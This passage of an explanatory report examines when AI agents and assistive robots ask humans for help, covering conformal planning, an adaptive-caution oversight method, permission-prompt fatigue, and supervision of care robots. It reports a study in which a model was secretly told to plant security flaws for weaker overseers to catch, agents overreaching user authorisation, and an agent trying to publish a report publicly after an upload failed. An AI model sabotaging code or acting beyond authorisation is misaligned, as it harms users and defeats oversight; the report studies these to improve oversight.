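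In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot perceives the objects correctly and can carry out the plan, and that people answer its questions correctly. If a robot asks in 67% of cases and people answer a tenth of its questions wrongly, its success rate could fall by almost 7 percentage points.

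Later work has tried to reduce how many questions the robot asks. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reports a planner that reached the same target success rates as KnowNo with shorter lists of options and far fewer unnecessary questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to need less help, then applies the usual conformal procedure when the robot is in use.

The guarantee is still an average over situations like the calibration examples. If 80% of situations are familiar and the robot is right in 95% of them, it can be right in only 45% of the rest and still average 85%. The average counts every error equally, whether the robot puts a sweet in the wrong pile or a metal bowl in the microwave. The guarantee also doesn't cover situations unlike the examples. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that had never seen a pet and tried to wash one with soap. A robot could be completely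 confident in that choice and therefore never ask.

### Adjusting caution after each outcome

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a method that doesn't assume new cases resemble old ones. An agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each one is. One of the options is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several weaker overseers then score every action, and the system chooses the action with the highest value of

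usefulness − λ × penalty

The penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between the action's score and the fallback's score. The overseers therefore don't have to agree on what the agent should do. However, an action they consider much better than the fallback also gets a penalty.

The number λ sets how cautious the system is, and it changes after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

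Here harm is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, α is the rate of harm the developers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. It takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the rise from one harmful action, so the long-run rate of harm settles at one action in 20.

The rate of harm over the first n actions is guaranteed to be at most

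α + (L/η + 1)/n

where L is how far λ would have to rise from its starting value before the system always chose the fallback. If L is 1.5 in the example, the limit is 11% after 100 actions and 5.6% after 1,000. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The main experiment used 300 real programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution, and each copy saw only four other files from the project. The least thorough solution was the fallback.

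| Method | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came very close to both targets, but it solved only about half as many problems as always choosing the most thorough solution. The overseers may also have contributed little. Choosing the most thorough solution for a random one in 11 problems, and the fallback for the rest, would also produce flaws in about 5% of cases. It would solve about 13.5% of the problems, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the method's 14.3%. Adjusting λ was more clearly useful. When the share of sabotaged solutions jumped from 20% to 80% partway through another test, the rate of flaws stayed within about two percentage points of the target, while a majority vote with an adjustable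 threshold exceeded it substantially.

Oversight reduced performance less in a text adventure game where players can lie, steal and betray others. An unconstrained agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agent scored about as many points as before. A language model decided what counted as a violation, so any violations it missed would not have affected λ.

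The method requires feedback soon after each action on whether that action caused harm, which is often impossible to get when oversight is difficult. It is also unsuitable for rare catastrophes, because it becomes slightly less cautious after every harmless action and corrects this only after something has gone wrong. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges this and recommends separate monitoring for extreme risks.

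### Do people catch dangerous requests?

When a machine should ask also depends on how likely the person is to stop a harmful action. Automation bias and approval fatigue both make this less likely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Careful users would also approve most requests if most were harmless, so the 97% approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness.

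A controlled test gives better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. With the numbers from the file-deletion example, asking these testers would prevent an expected harm of about 1.4, well below the burden of asking, which is 4, while the automated check would prevent 8.9.

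A person reviewing what the check let through would have added little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing individual approvals with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked through quickly from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Even so, a catch rate of 17% early in a session is very low.

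The check is weaker on the agent's real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

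People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately stopped about 60% of these overreaching actions, approving 96 of 238. They saw only 18 requests, which described each action without recommending approval. Overreach was also far more common than it would normally be, which probably made people more suspicious.

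Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Setting rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11, but the group stopped only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Of the 148 that went through, people had approved 133 when asked.

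### From approving to interrupting

Many users of coding agents stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, which can work if they notice a problem before the damage is done. The agent also sometimes stops to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it does so more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

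Other users turn the requests off. Anthropic found in 2026 that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

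Asking less often could therefore make a system safer. In a simulation by Turan, a reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points per request, to a minimum of 20%. When the system asked about every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through. When it asked about only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% got through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. These results depend on the assumed decline in attention, which Turan did not measure in people. But they show that a rule for when to ask should account for how each request affects the reviewer's attention to later ones.

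### What the request shows

Reducing the number of requests is not enough if people can't judge the ones that remain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which the request gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line.

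One alternative is to ask people to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, though they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety. But a plan doesn't cover everything an agent might do when it meets an obstacle. At Anthropic, when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do.

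*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Suppose an agent copies customers' payment records into a spreadsheet for an internal report, and an hour later asks to email the spreadsheet to a supplier. Both steps look routine, and a user who sees only the file name and the address has no reason to refuse the second. To give the user a fair chance of stopping it, the agent would have to say in its request that the spreadsheet contains payment records and that the supplier is outside the company.

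## Why assistive robots near patients are hard to supervise

Assistive robots help ill, frail or disabled people eat, dress, get out of bed or exercise, or help staff by fetching and carrying things. The overseer is usually a nurse or carer with other patients, and a patient may feel harm before anyone else can see it.

### Products, trials and prototypes

Rehabilitation robots, which guide an arm or leg through exercises, are among the better-established assistive robots. Companies also sell feeding arms and wheelchair-mounted arms, which the user typically controls with a button or joystick. Robots that dress people are mostly still research projects. *Safety in close human-robot interaction* (Valori, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2023) describes some medical robots as mature, but says that more are still in development or just entering clinical practice.

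Many of the robots that hospitals and clinics have tried involve little physical contact. Valori and colleagues mention a primary care clinic in Singapore that introduced a robot to take temperatures, check masks and disinfect with ultraviolet light. For *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, Tan, Chan and Taye (2026) interviewed nurses in 2023 and 2024 at a Singapore hospital that had run small pilots of robots that delivered supplies or showed patients information. No robot was a routine part of bedside nursing there at the time.

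Robots that move a patient's body are often at an earlier stage. *Assistive robots in healthcare*, from the University of York, describes CHIRON, a prototype that hangs from the ceiling and supports frail older people. Its developers have preliminary models that use sensor data to recognise the stages of standing up. In Germany, the PfleKoRo project set out to adapt a KUKA robot arm to turn and hold bedridden patients. Such robots may work in a demonstration without any ward relying on them.

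### The time it takes to watch

Suppose a carer needs 30 minutes to feed a patient. If the carer has to watch a feeding robot for the whole meal, the robot saves no time, and somebody still has to set it up and clean it. The robot saves labour only if the carer can leave. Suppose, then, that the carer has six patients, each with a robot, and spends 30 seconds with each in turn. Ignoring the walk between beds, a patient who gets into difficulty just as the carer leaves will wait two and a half minutes for help.

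Robots that turn or lift patients can save nursing time even if a nurse supervises them continuously, because these jobs often take two people and the robot replaces only the second. If two nurses need five minutes to turn a heavy patient, the job uses ten minutes of nursing time. One nurse with a robot saves time if the whole job, including fetching the robot, takes less than ten minutes.

Even a nurse who is watching may react too late. If a robot arm moves at 50 cm per second and the nurse needs one second to notice a problem and press the stop button, the arm will travel 50 cm before it begins to brake. At 5 cm per second it would travel only 5 cm, but it would need 20 seconds to cover a metre. If the arm is already pressing on the patient's skin, there is no distance left in which to stop it.

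### What nurses expect

Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues asked 16 nurses in three focus groups about the planned PfleKoRo robot for *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (2022). Nine worked in a nursing home, five in intensive care and two on ordinary wards. They also interviewed four intensive care patients and four relatives. None of the participants had used the robot.

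The researchers had not planned to ask about safety, but the nurses raised it. When each could name up to three priorities, they named safety ten times and the effort of using the robot eight times. One nurse said that because the robot would take voice commands and then act by itself, "if I'm not stood right next to it, impossible to control it that way". Others worried about broken bones if a patient's muscles resisted the movement, and about who would be liable for a mistake.

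Another nurse described a problem that a stop button wouldn't solve. When two nurses turn a patient, the one on the far side may see a wound and mention it. If a robot replaced that nurse, it would turn the patient without reporting the wound, and the remaining nurse couldn't see it.

Some participants were more positive. One nurse liked the idea of not having to wait for a colleague. A patient was not afraid of the robot because "when a person is there too, everything is okay". The patient's comment is a reason to introduce such robots with a nurse present, but it doesn't show that patients would accept being alone with one. Six of the eight patients and relatives brought up staffing levels, and some participants feared that managers would count the robot as a member of staff.

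Tan and colleagues interviewed 16 nurses from four general medical wards in one public hospital. The nurses hoped that robots would help with lifting and simple requests, such as bringing water. But one said, "You still need to check the robot because it is about patient safety", and another wondered whether a robot would help or create extra work. A third thought staff should know how to override a malfunctioning robot and take over.

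All 16 participants were women aged 21 to 32, and only one had more than five years' experience, so older colleagues might see different risks. Both studies are good evidence of how nurses understand their own work, including what they notice at a bedside, but weaker evidence of how often a robot would go wrong, because they collected expectations of robots rather than experience with them.

### Harm that no sensor reports in time

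A robot can measure whether it has turned a patient onto the left side, but not directly whether the movement hurt. So a completed turn is only a proxy for a turn that did the patient no harm.

Some harm also appears too late to trace easily to one action. Skin damage from pressure or rubbing may become visible only hours or days later. Nurses in the German study worried that residents would lose abilities they still had if the robot took over too much. A robot completes its task every time it lifts someone who could have stood up with encouragement, but the person's loss of strength may take weeks to show.

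Fear and loss of dignity may leave no physical trace. One German nurse thought a patient might feel like an item being mass-processed, because people know robot arms mainly from car factories. Patients with dementia may be especially frightened when a machine appears beside the bed and may be unable to explain why they are upset.

Researchers have tried to measure some of these hidden effects. In a pilot study that Valori and colleagues summarise, a rehabilitation robot estimated muscle tone during hand exercises in people with and without spasticity, a condition that makes muscles stiff. The estimates distinguished the two groups, and every participant finished without an adverse event. However, the robot produced an estimate only every few minutes, which may be enough to adjust a therapy session but is too slow to stop a painful movement.

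Asking the patient works only if the patient can answer. Some patients may be unable to speak, press a button or understand the question, and a voice-controlled robot may not recognise a weak voice or an unfamiliar accent. Nielsen and colleagues required their robot to handle different voices, accents and skin colours equally well, because its cameras might otherwise measure the position of a dark-skinned patient's leg incorrectly.

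The same study interviewed only patients with enough language and cognitive ability to take part. This was reasonable for interviews, but it left out many of the people who would depend most on a robot for bedridden patients. A carer who knows one of these patients may recognise pain from a grimace or a stiffened arm, which is one reason a remote camera is a poor substitute for a person in the room.

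### What accident records can show

Neither group of nurses had such robots in routine bedside use, so neither could report injuries from it. The rehabilitation pilot ended without an adverse event, but small studies can't rule out uncommon injuries. Even 300 lifts without an injury would rule out only injury rates above about 1%. At a 1% rate, a ward that does 20 lifts a day would have an injury every five days on average.

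Official incident reports cover many more patients, but they include a harm only if somebody notices it, connects it with the robot and reports it. European rules on medical devices require manufacturers to report serious incidents, which broadly means deaths and serious harm to health. A bruise or a frightening experience would usually not qualify. Calculating an injury rate from the reports also requires knowing how many times the robots were used. A low number of reports could mean that robots are safe, that few hospitals use them, or that staff attribute the injuries to something else.

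### What fixed limits can prevent

Engineers can prevent some injuries without relying on anyone's attention. They can cap the speed and force of a robot's arm, round its edges, and fit an emergency stop. Another method, speed and separation monitoring, keeps the robot far enough from people that it can always stop before touching them. This suits a delivery robot in a corridor, but it can't protect a patient during feeding, dressing or lifting, because those tasks require the robot to come close or make contact.

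Designers need to know how much force is safe when a robot touches a patient. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the international safety standard ISO 13482, states that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions existed when it was published. A limit that protects a healthy adult may also be too high for someone with fragile skin or brittle bones.

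An emergency stop also has limits, because a patient halfway out of a chair needs the robot to either finish the movement or lower them gently. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft revision of the standard, lists power failure and shutdown as hazards.

| Situation | What a fixed limit can do | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The arm approaches a patient | Keep it slow | Whether the patient is too frightened to continue |
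| The arm presses on skin | Cap the force | Whether this pressure hurts this patient |
| The robot lifts a patient | Refuse loads above its rating | Whether to finish the lift or lower the patient |
| The patient turns away from a spoon | Stop the spoon short of the face | Whether the patient is full, in pain or about to choke |

The hazards in the last column depend on context. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The movement may be almost the same in both cases, so a limit on speed or force wouldn't tell them apart. The article proposes explicit rules for the AI system, safety checks at several stages, and training data that includes safety information. These measures might stop the robot from pouring hot water onto a hand, but they would help less with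 pain that the robot can't detect.

The safety standard ISO 13482 covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people, but not robots that count as medical devices. It also leaves out ethical issues, according to a consumer guide from BSI, the British standards body. The 2014 edition was still current in August 2026. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was awaiting final approval in June and also excludes medical uses. The replacement's 2024 draft had separate clauses on mental stress, physical contact, and autonomous decisions and actions, so the final version is likely to cover more than collisions.

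Factory robots adapted for patient care raise the same questions. The current standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes medical and healthcare robots, so meeting it doesn't show that an arm is safe beside a patient's bed.

### European law after the 2026 changes

In the European Union, the rules depend largely on what the manufacturer intends the robot to do. A robot for treating patients or compensating for a disability will often count as a medical device, while one that fetches water is more likely to count as machinery. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers software and autonomous systems as well as mechanical dangers, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety.

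Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, override its decisions, and stop it in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias.

These duties don't yet apply to robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also changed which robots they will reach directly:

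- For medical devices, Article 14 will apply directly if the AI is a safety component, or is itself the device, and the device needs an independent conformity assessment. The European Commission may limit this requirement where the rules on medical devices already give equal protection.
- For machinery, Article 14 will not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date.

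EUROGIP notes that the effect on machinery will depend on the requirements the Commission writes. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers*, an opinion article in Social Europe, calls the removal of machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements concerning. The legislation requires a consistent level of protection, so the change does not have to weaken safety, but nobody can check this until the new requirements exist.

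The 2026 regulation also narrows what counts as a safety function. AI that only assists the user or adds convenience no longer has one. Detecting people in a robot's path is clearly a safety function, but choosing how a feeding arm moves might not be. The system that controls the arm could still count as a safety component, because the definition also includes parts whose failure endangers people.

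Older designs may be exempt from the requirements for years. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a medical robot before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk, the robot's autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require anyone to watch a robot continuously. For a robot that lifts patients, this would probably mean a trained nurse in the room, with a stop control within reach and a safe way to lower the patient. For a delivery robot, having staff respond to an alarm might be enough. Tan and colleagues also recommend clear limits on the robot's tasks, rules for when it must hand over to staff, and procedures for breakdowns.

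A hospital also has to give someone the time and authority to intervene. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But Article 26 is not among the provisions the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. If a lifting robot counts as machinery, a care home that uses it might therefore have no duty under the AI Act to provide a trained overseer, even though the robot is designed for human oversight. Laws on patient care and workplace safety may still require one.

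## How assistive robots learn from and call on patients and carers

A hospital may have no trained supervisor free to stay with a robot, but the patient is always there, so some research groups have built robots that ask the patient questions. Other groups have a robot learn from a therapist first and then work by itself.

Few papers connect this work with scalable oversight. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, comes close by defining assistive robotics as a value alignment problem, in which a robot has to find out what a particular person wants and act on it. Newman warns that people may judge an abstract situation differently from how they would during the task, and that their preferences can change while the robot is helping. Treating a patient's attention as an oversight budget, or an unnoticed injury as an unobserved reward, is an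 inference that goes beyond Newman's paper. The problems have a similar form, but methods that work for software may not work for a robot that feeds a patient.

### A failed bite or another question

To pick up food, a feeding robot has to tilt its fork for a soft slice of banana but push firmly for a carrot. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that could choose between six ways of skewering a piece or ask the person which one to use.

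They first ran an online study to measure how much of a burden a robot's questions are. People added numbers or transcribed a video while a simulated robot interrupted them every minute or two. It asked them to name a food, draw a box around it or explain why the robot had failed to pick it up. The participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who imitated such limitations, and 89 people without any. After each question, they rated how demanding it was. The average workload score was 0.40 for the people with mobility limitations and the therapists together, and 0.36 for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was nearly 0.3.

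Banerjee and colleagues then trained a model to predict the workload of the next question from the earlier ones. The robot asks when

G > w × predicted workload

Here w sets how much the workload counts, and G is an optimistic estimate of the second-best method's success rate minus a pessimistic estimate of the best one's. Suppose the robot estimates a success rate of 70% for its best method and 60% for the next, each plus or minus 20 points. G is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the predicted workload is 0.4 and w is 0.5, the robot asks for help, because G is more than 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Once experience has narrowed both margins to 5 points, G is zero and the robot goes ahead without asking.

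G reflects the risk of choosing the wrong method, not the risk of dropping the food. If a robot is certain that its best method works 20% of the time and its second-best works 10% of the time, it would not ask for help, even though four bites in five would fail. This makes sense within the model because the person can only pick one of the same six methods, but a real person might suggest cutting the food smaller.

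In a simulation with bananas and carrots, the predicted burden of asking for help strongly affected how often the robot asked and succeeded. Using workload ratings from people without limitations, it asked about 87% of foods, and its attempts succeeded 67% of the time on average. Using ratings from the people with limitations and the therapists, it asked about only 33% of foods to spare users the workload, and succeeded 34% of the time. A robot that never asked succeeded 29% of the time, and one that always asked succeeded 73% of the time. On a combined score for success and workload, the selective robot did no better than either of them in this setting.

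Nineteen people then tried a real robot arm with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The selective robot succeeded 26% more often than the robot that never asked. The robot that always asked succeeded slightly more often still, but the selective robot raised people's workload 47% less. Most of its questions were about the banana.

Only one of the 19 participants, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, had severe mobility limitations. This person reported little burden from any version, perhaps because the questions were simple or because the participant often asks for help in daily life. One person's response isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to learn each user's tolerance for questions instead of assuming that disabled people want fewer.

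### Feeding robots outside the laboratory

Home trials have been small. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports that a man with a motor impairment used a PR2, a large research robot, to feed himself at home for three days. It reports 70 feeding runs without an anomaly. Even if these were the only runs, the true failure rate could still be about 4%.

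*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* describes a later system that gives the user much more control. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues developed it with two men with quadriplegia. One had often gone without food because he was uncomfortable being fed by anyone except his mother. He said that with a robot, "it would be me feeding me".

The user taps a piece of food on a camera image, and the software proposes three outlines to choose from. The user can pause the arm, send it back or redirect it at any time, and has an emergency stop within reach. The arm also stops automatically if it meets a force above 1 newton near the face, 50 newtons while skewering food or 4 newtons elsewhere. A separate program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and stop button are connected, and the arm stops if it receives no all-clear for half a second.

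Five users and Jonathan Ko, one of the two co-designers, each ate a meal with the robot in a cafeteria, office or conference room. Ko then used it at home for five days and ate ten meals. Most users rated it better than a carer for independence and control. According to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), the robot picked up main-course items about 80% of the time in the first study. Users elsewhere had named 80% as the threshold for success. At home, the default settings worked poorly when Ko ate in dim light or in bed, but he could adjust the robot and finished every meal.

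Here the person who feels the harm also controls the robot, which avoids much of the delay in calling a nurse. But somebody still has to cut up the food and set up the robot, and the user has to be able to operate it. Nanavati and colleagues list coughing among the events the system must handle, and a person who is choking may not be able to press anything.

*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes another five-day home trial, with two people who also took part in the research. The paper lists cost, complexity and limited adaptability as remaining barriers. The arm and equipment that Nanavati and colleagues used cost about $50,000, compared with $8,625 for Obi, a simpler commercial feeding robot.

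### Learning from a therapist

A patient with dementia may be unable to explain what kind of help works. Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing CARESSER*, describe a robot that learns this from a therapist. The patient has to find five of 15 numbered tokens on a board and put them in order. The robot can give seven levels of help, from saying whose turn it is to handing over the right token. It learns which level to use as follows:

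1. The therapist scores from 0 to 5 how likely the patient is to do various things, such as choose the right token on the second attempt.
2. The therapist runs six sessions with the patient. The board records the moves, and an experimenter labels the help.
3. Software builds one statistical model of the patient and one of the therapist, then simulates many more sessions between them.
4. Inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it, produces a reward for this patient. The robot's policy maximises that reward.
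5. The robot runs a session, updates both models and repeats steps 3 and 4 before the next one.

The simulated patient is useful because six sessions can't cover every situation. Each update gives the old probability a weight of 0.4 and the latest session a weight of 0.6. If the model put the chance of a correct second attempt at 60% and the patient managed 90% in the latest session, the new figure is 78%. The simulator shifts towards less help when patients do better than they did with the therapist, and towards more when they do worse. This is meant to keep the exercise challenging but not frustrating.

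The therapist's teaching quickly loses influence under this rule. By the sixth robot session, the original probabilities have a weight of only about 1%. The updates to the therapist model come from help that the robot itself gave, so they include no new judgement from the therapist about whether that help was good. The therapist did rate the robot's actions, but the researchers used these ratings to evaluate the robot, not to train it.

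Twenty-two patients with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment completed six sessions with one therapist and, about a week later, six with the robot. The therapist's average rating of the robot rose from 3.5 out of 5 in the first session to 4.8 in the last. With the robot, patients needed an average of 9.4 attempts per session, compared with 11.6 with the therapist, and their results varied less from session to session. They found the robot's sessions more mentally demanding, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 5.2 for the therapist's.

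The comparison between robot and therapist is weak because every patient met the robot second, and the robot's novelty may have helped them concentrate. The ratings are better evidence, but they show only that the robot came to act as this therapist wanted, and he had helped to design its behaviour and had provided the demonstrations. Steady scores are also only a proxy, since the study did not measure whether anybody's memory improved.

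Some of the robot's most important behaviour was fixed in advance. It stopped moving its arm whenever a patient picked up a token, and it called the therapist when it couldn't correct a problem on the board. Andriella and colleagues found these calls very helpful, partly because patients didn't feel they had broken the system. The robot did not understand speech, although most patients tried to talk to it. It would not have responded to a patient who said they felt ill, so it helped that the therapist and an experimenter stayed in the room.

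### A proposal for supervision by nurses

On a ward, a nurse may have six or more patients and can't stay with just one. In *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics*, Kim (2026) proposes a way for nurses to train and supervise robots there. The proposal, published on 5 October 2026, is conceptual and untested. Kim did not design it with practising nurses, but calls for working with them before anyone builds the system.

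Nurses would first sort tasks into four groups. The robot could carry supplies by itself, but would need a nurse's confirmation before delivering something to a particular patient. It could help to move a patient only after passing further tests. It would not be allowed to give medication or make clinical decisions. Nurses would then use virtual reality to demonstrate tasks, correct the robot's attempts, mark unsafe actions and set the thresholds at which it must ask for help.

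During use, the robot would continuously estimate its confidence, for example by conformal prediction. It would stop at once if its confidence fell below the threshold for the task, if it exceeded a force limit or if it did not recognise the situation. A nurse could also override it, with a target response time of less than 500 milliseconds, presumably measured from the nurse's command. An arm moving at 50 cm per second could travel 25 cm in that time, on top of the distance it covers before the nurse notices a problem.

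The system would log its decisions, confidence scores, calls for help and overrides for safety reviews and further training. A few seconds of a nurse's attention could then provide lasting feedback. But if no nurse was watching, the absence of an override doesn't mean that the action was acceptable. Training should treat the feedback on that action as unobserved, like the hidden rewards in the plant-watering experiments.

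Kim proposes that the robot pass tests in virtual reality, in a digital model of the ward and in a real area without patients before a supervised trial on the ward. If its performance got worse, it would have to return to an earlier stage. Kim leaves it to future trials to set the numerical thresholds and to determine how many calls nurses can handle before the interruptions do more harm than good.

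### Who answers the calls, and who listens to the alerts

A hospital could send the robots' calls to a remote operator who supervises several robots at once. None of the studies above tested this, so they don't show how many robots one person could safely supervise. As a simple estimate, suppose each robot calls once an hour at a random moment and each call takes three minutes. With ten robots, the operator would be busy half the time and the average wait would be about a minute and a half. With 18 robots, the operator would be busy 90% of the time and the average wait would be more than 13 minutes. Waits would be longer if calls clustered at mealtimes.

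A remote operator can look at a camera image and say which cup to take, but can't catch a falling patient. Remote help therefore suits questions that aren't urgent, provided the robot can wait safely for an answer. Urgent calls would still have to go to someone on the ward.

Robots also require the patient's attention. Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions*, social care guidance published by the University of York, discusses robots that remind people to take medicine or turn off the oven. Designers often leave the action to the person to help them stay independent, so an alert doesn't prevent harm if the person ignores it. People who find a robot annoying may ignore it or switch it off.

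Menon advises giving up some routine interruptions to protect the important ones. When the robot estimates that the user is close to losing patience, it should drop or delay alerts that don't concern safety, approach more slowly or lower its volume. Approval fatigue among people who supervise coding agents is a similar problem.

It is hard to decide what counts as routine. Menon gives the example of offering food or drink. Skipping one offer does little harm to most people, but a frail patient who forgets to drink could become dehydrated if the robot kept skipping them. Staff could set a minimum number of offers for such a patient and let the robot cut back on conversation instead.

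### When patient, nurse and family disagree

So far, one person has decided the right answer. The diner chose the bite, and the therapist decided what good help was. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) describes a harder case, in which people disagree. María lives alone after a stroke. Her son Matthew wants a robot to monitor her health and send him alerts, but she thinks this is unnecessary and wants to keep her independence. Her clinician may have a third opinion.

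Ghosh and colleagues call it robot-mediated paternalism when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who doesn't want the action or doesn't know its purpose. By this definition, sending the alerts without María's consent would be paternalistic even if an alert saved her life. The researchers accept that good care sometimes involves overriding a person's decision, for example to keep somebody with dementia safe, but they object to doing so merely because the person is disabled. They don't say who should prevail if María and Matthew can't agree, but they plan a checklist to help designers make such conflicts explicit.

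Ordinary reward modelling could hide the conflict. Suppose developers ask María, Matthew and the clinician whether the robot should send alerts, and train on all three answers. The model would learn that people prefer alerts by two to one. Adding answers from more relatives would strengthen that preference without making the result fairer to María.

It would be better to record who gave each verdict and what that person could judge. The clinician can estimate the risk of another stroke, while María knows how it feels to be watched at home. Matthew might know what she would want if she later became unable to say. Before training starts, people should decide who has the final say on each question. This recommendation follows from the objection to paternalism, not from experiments with robots. Kim makes a related proposal that hospitals tell patients when robots are working around them and let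 them decline.

### A robot that hands out drinks

Suppose a ward wants a robot to hand drinks to 20 patients with swallowing difficulties. In some of these patients, thin liquids can enter the airway, so clinicians may prescribe thickened drinks or forbid drinking altogether. None of the studies above involved such a robot, but their methods suggest how a ward could divide the decisions.

Clinical staff would decide in advance which patients may drink, what they may drink and how thick it must be. Kim's scheme treats these as clinical decisions, which the robot may never make. A nurse would confirm the drink and check that the patient was sitting up. The robot would put the cup in the patient's hand or on the table but never bring it to the patient's mouth, and its speed and force would have fixed limits. If 20 patients each have six drinks a day and a confirmation takes one minute, confirming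 every drink takes two hours a day. Confirming each patient's drinks once per eight-hour shift takes one hour a day, but misses a patient whose swallowing gets worse between confirmations.

The robot could use occasional feedback to learn things that are less dangerous to get wrong, such as which hand a patient prefers, how long to wait for an answer and when an offer is welcome. A patient could correct it during the task, and a nurse could demonstrate a few handovers. Developers should not reward it for each drink that a patient accepts. A thirsty patient who dislikes thickened drinks may accept plain water, so this reward would favour the drink that could harm them.

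The robot should always call a nurse in certain situations, however confident it is. For example, it should call if the cup doesn't match the patient's record, or if the patient has slumped, coughs, sounds different after a sip or repeatedly refuses the drink. While it waits, the robot should stop offering the drink and, if it still has the cup, keep it out of the patient's reach. It can't take a cup from the patient's hand without risking a spill or a struggle, so a nurse has to be close enough to come quickly. Coughing will cause false alarms, but missing a patient who is choking is far worse than an unnecessary visit.

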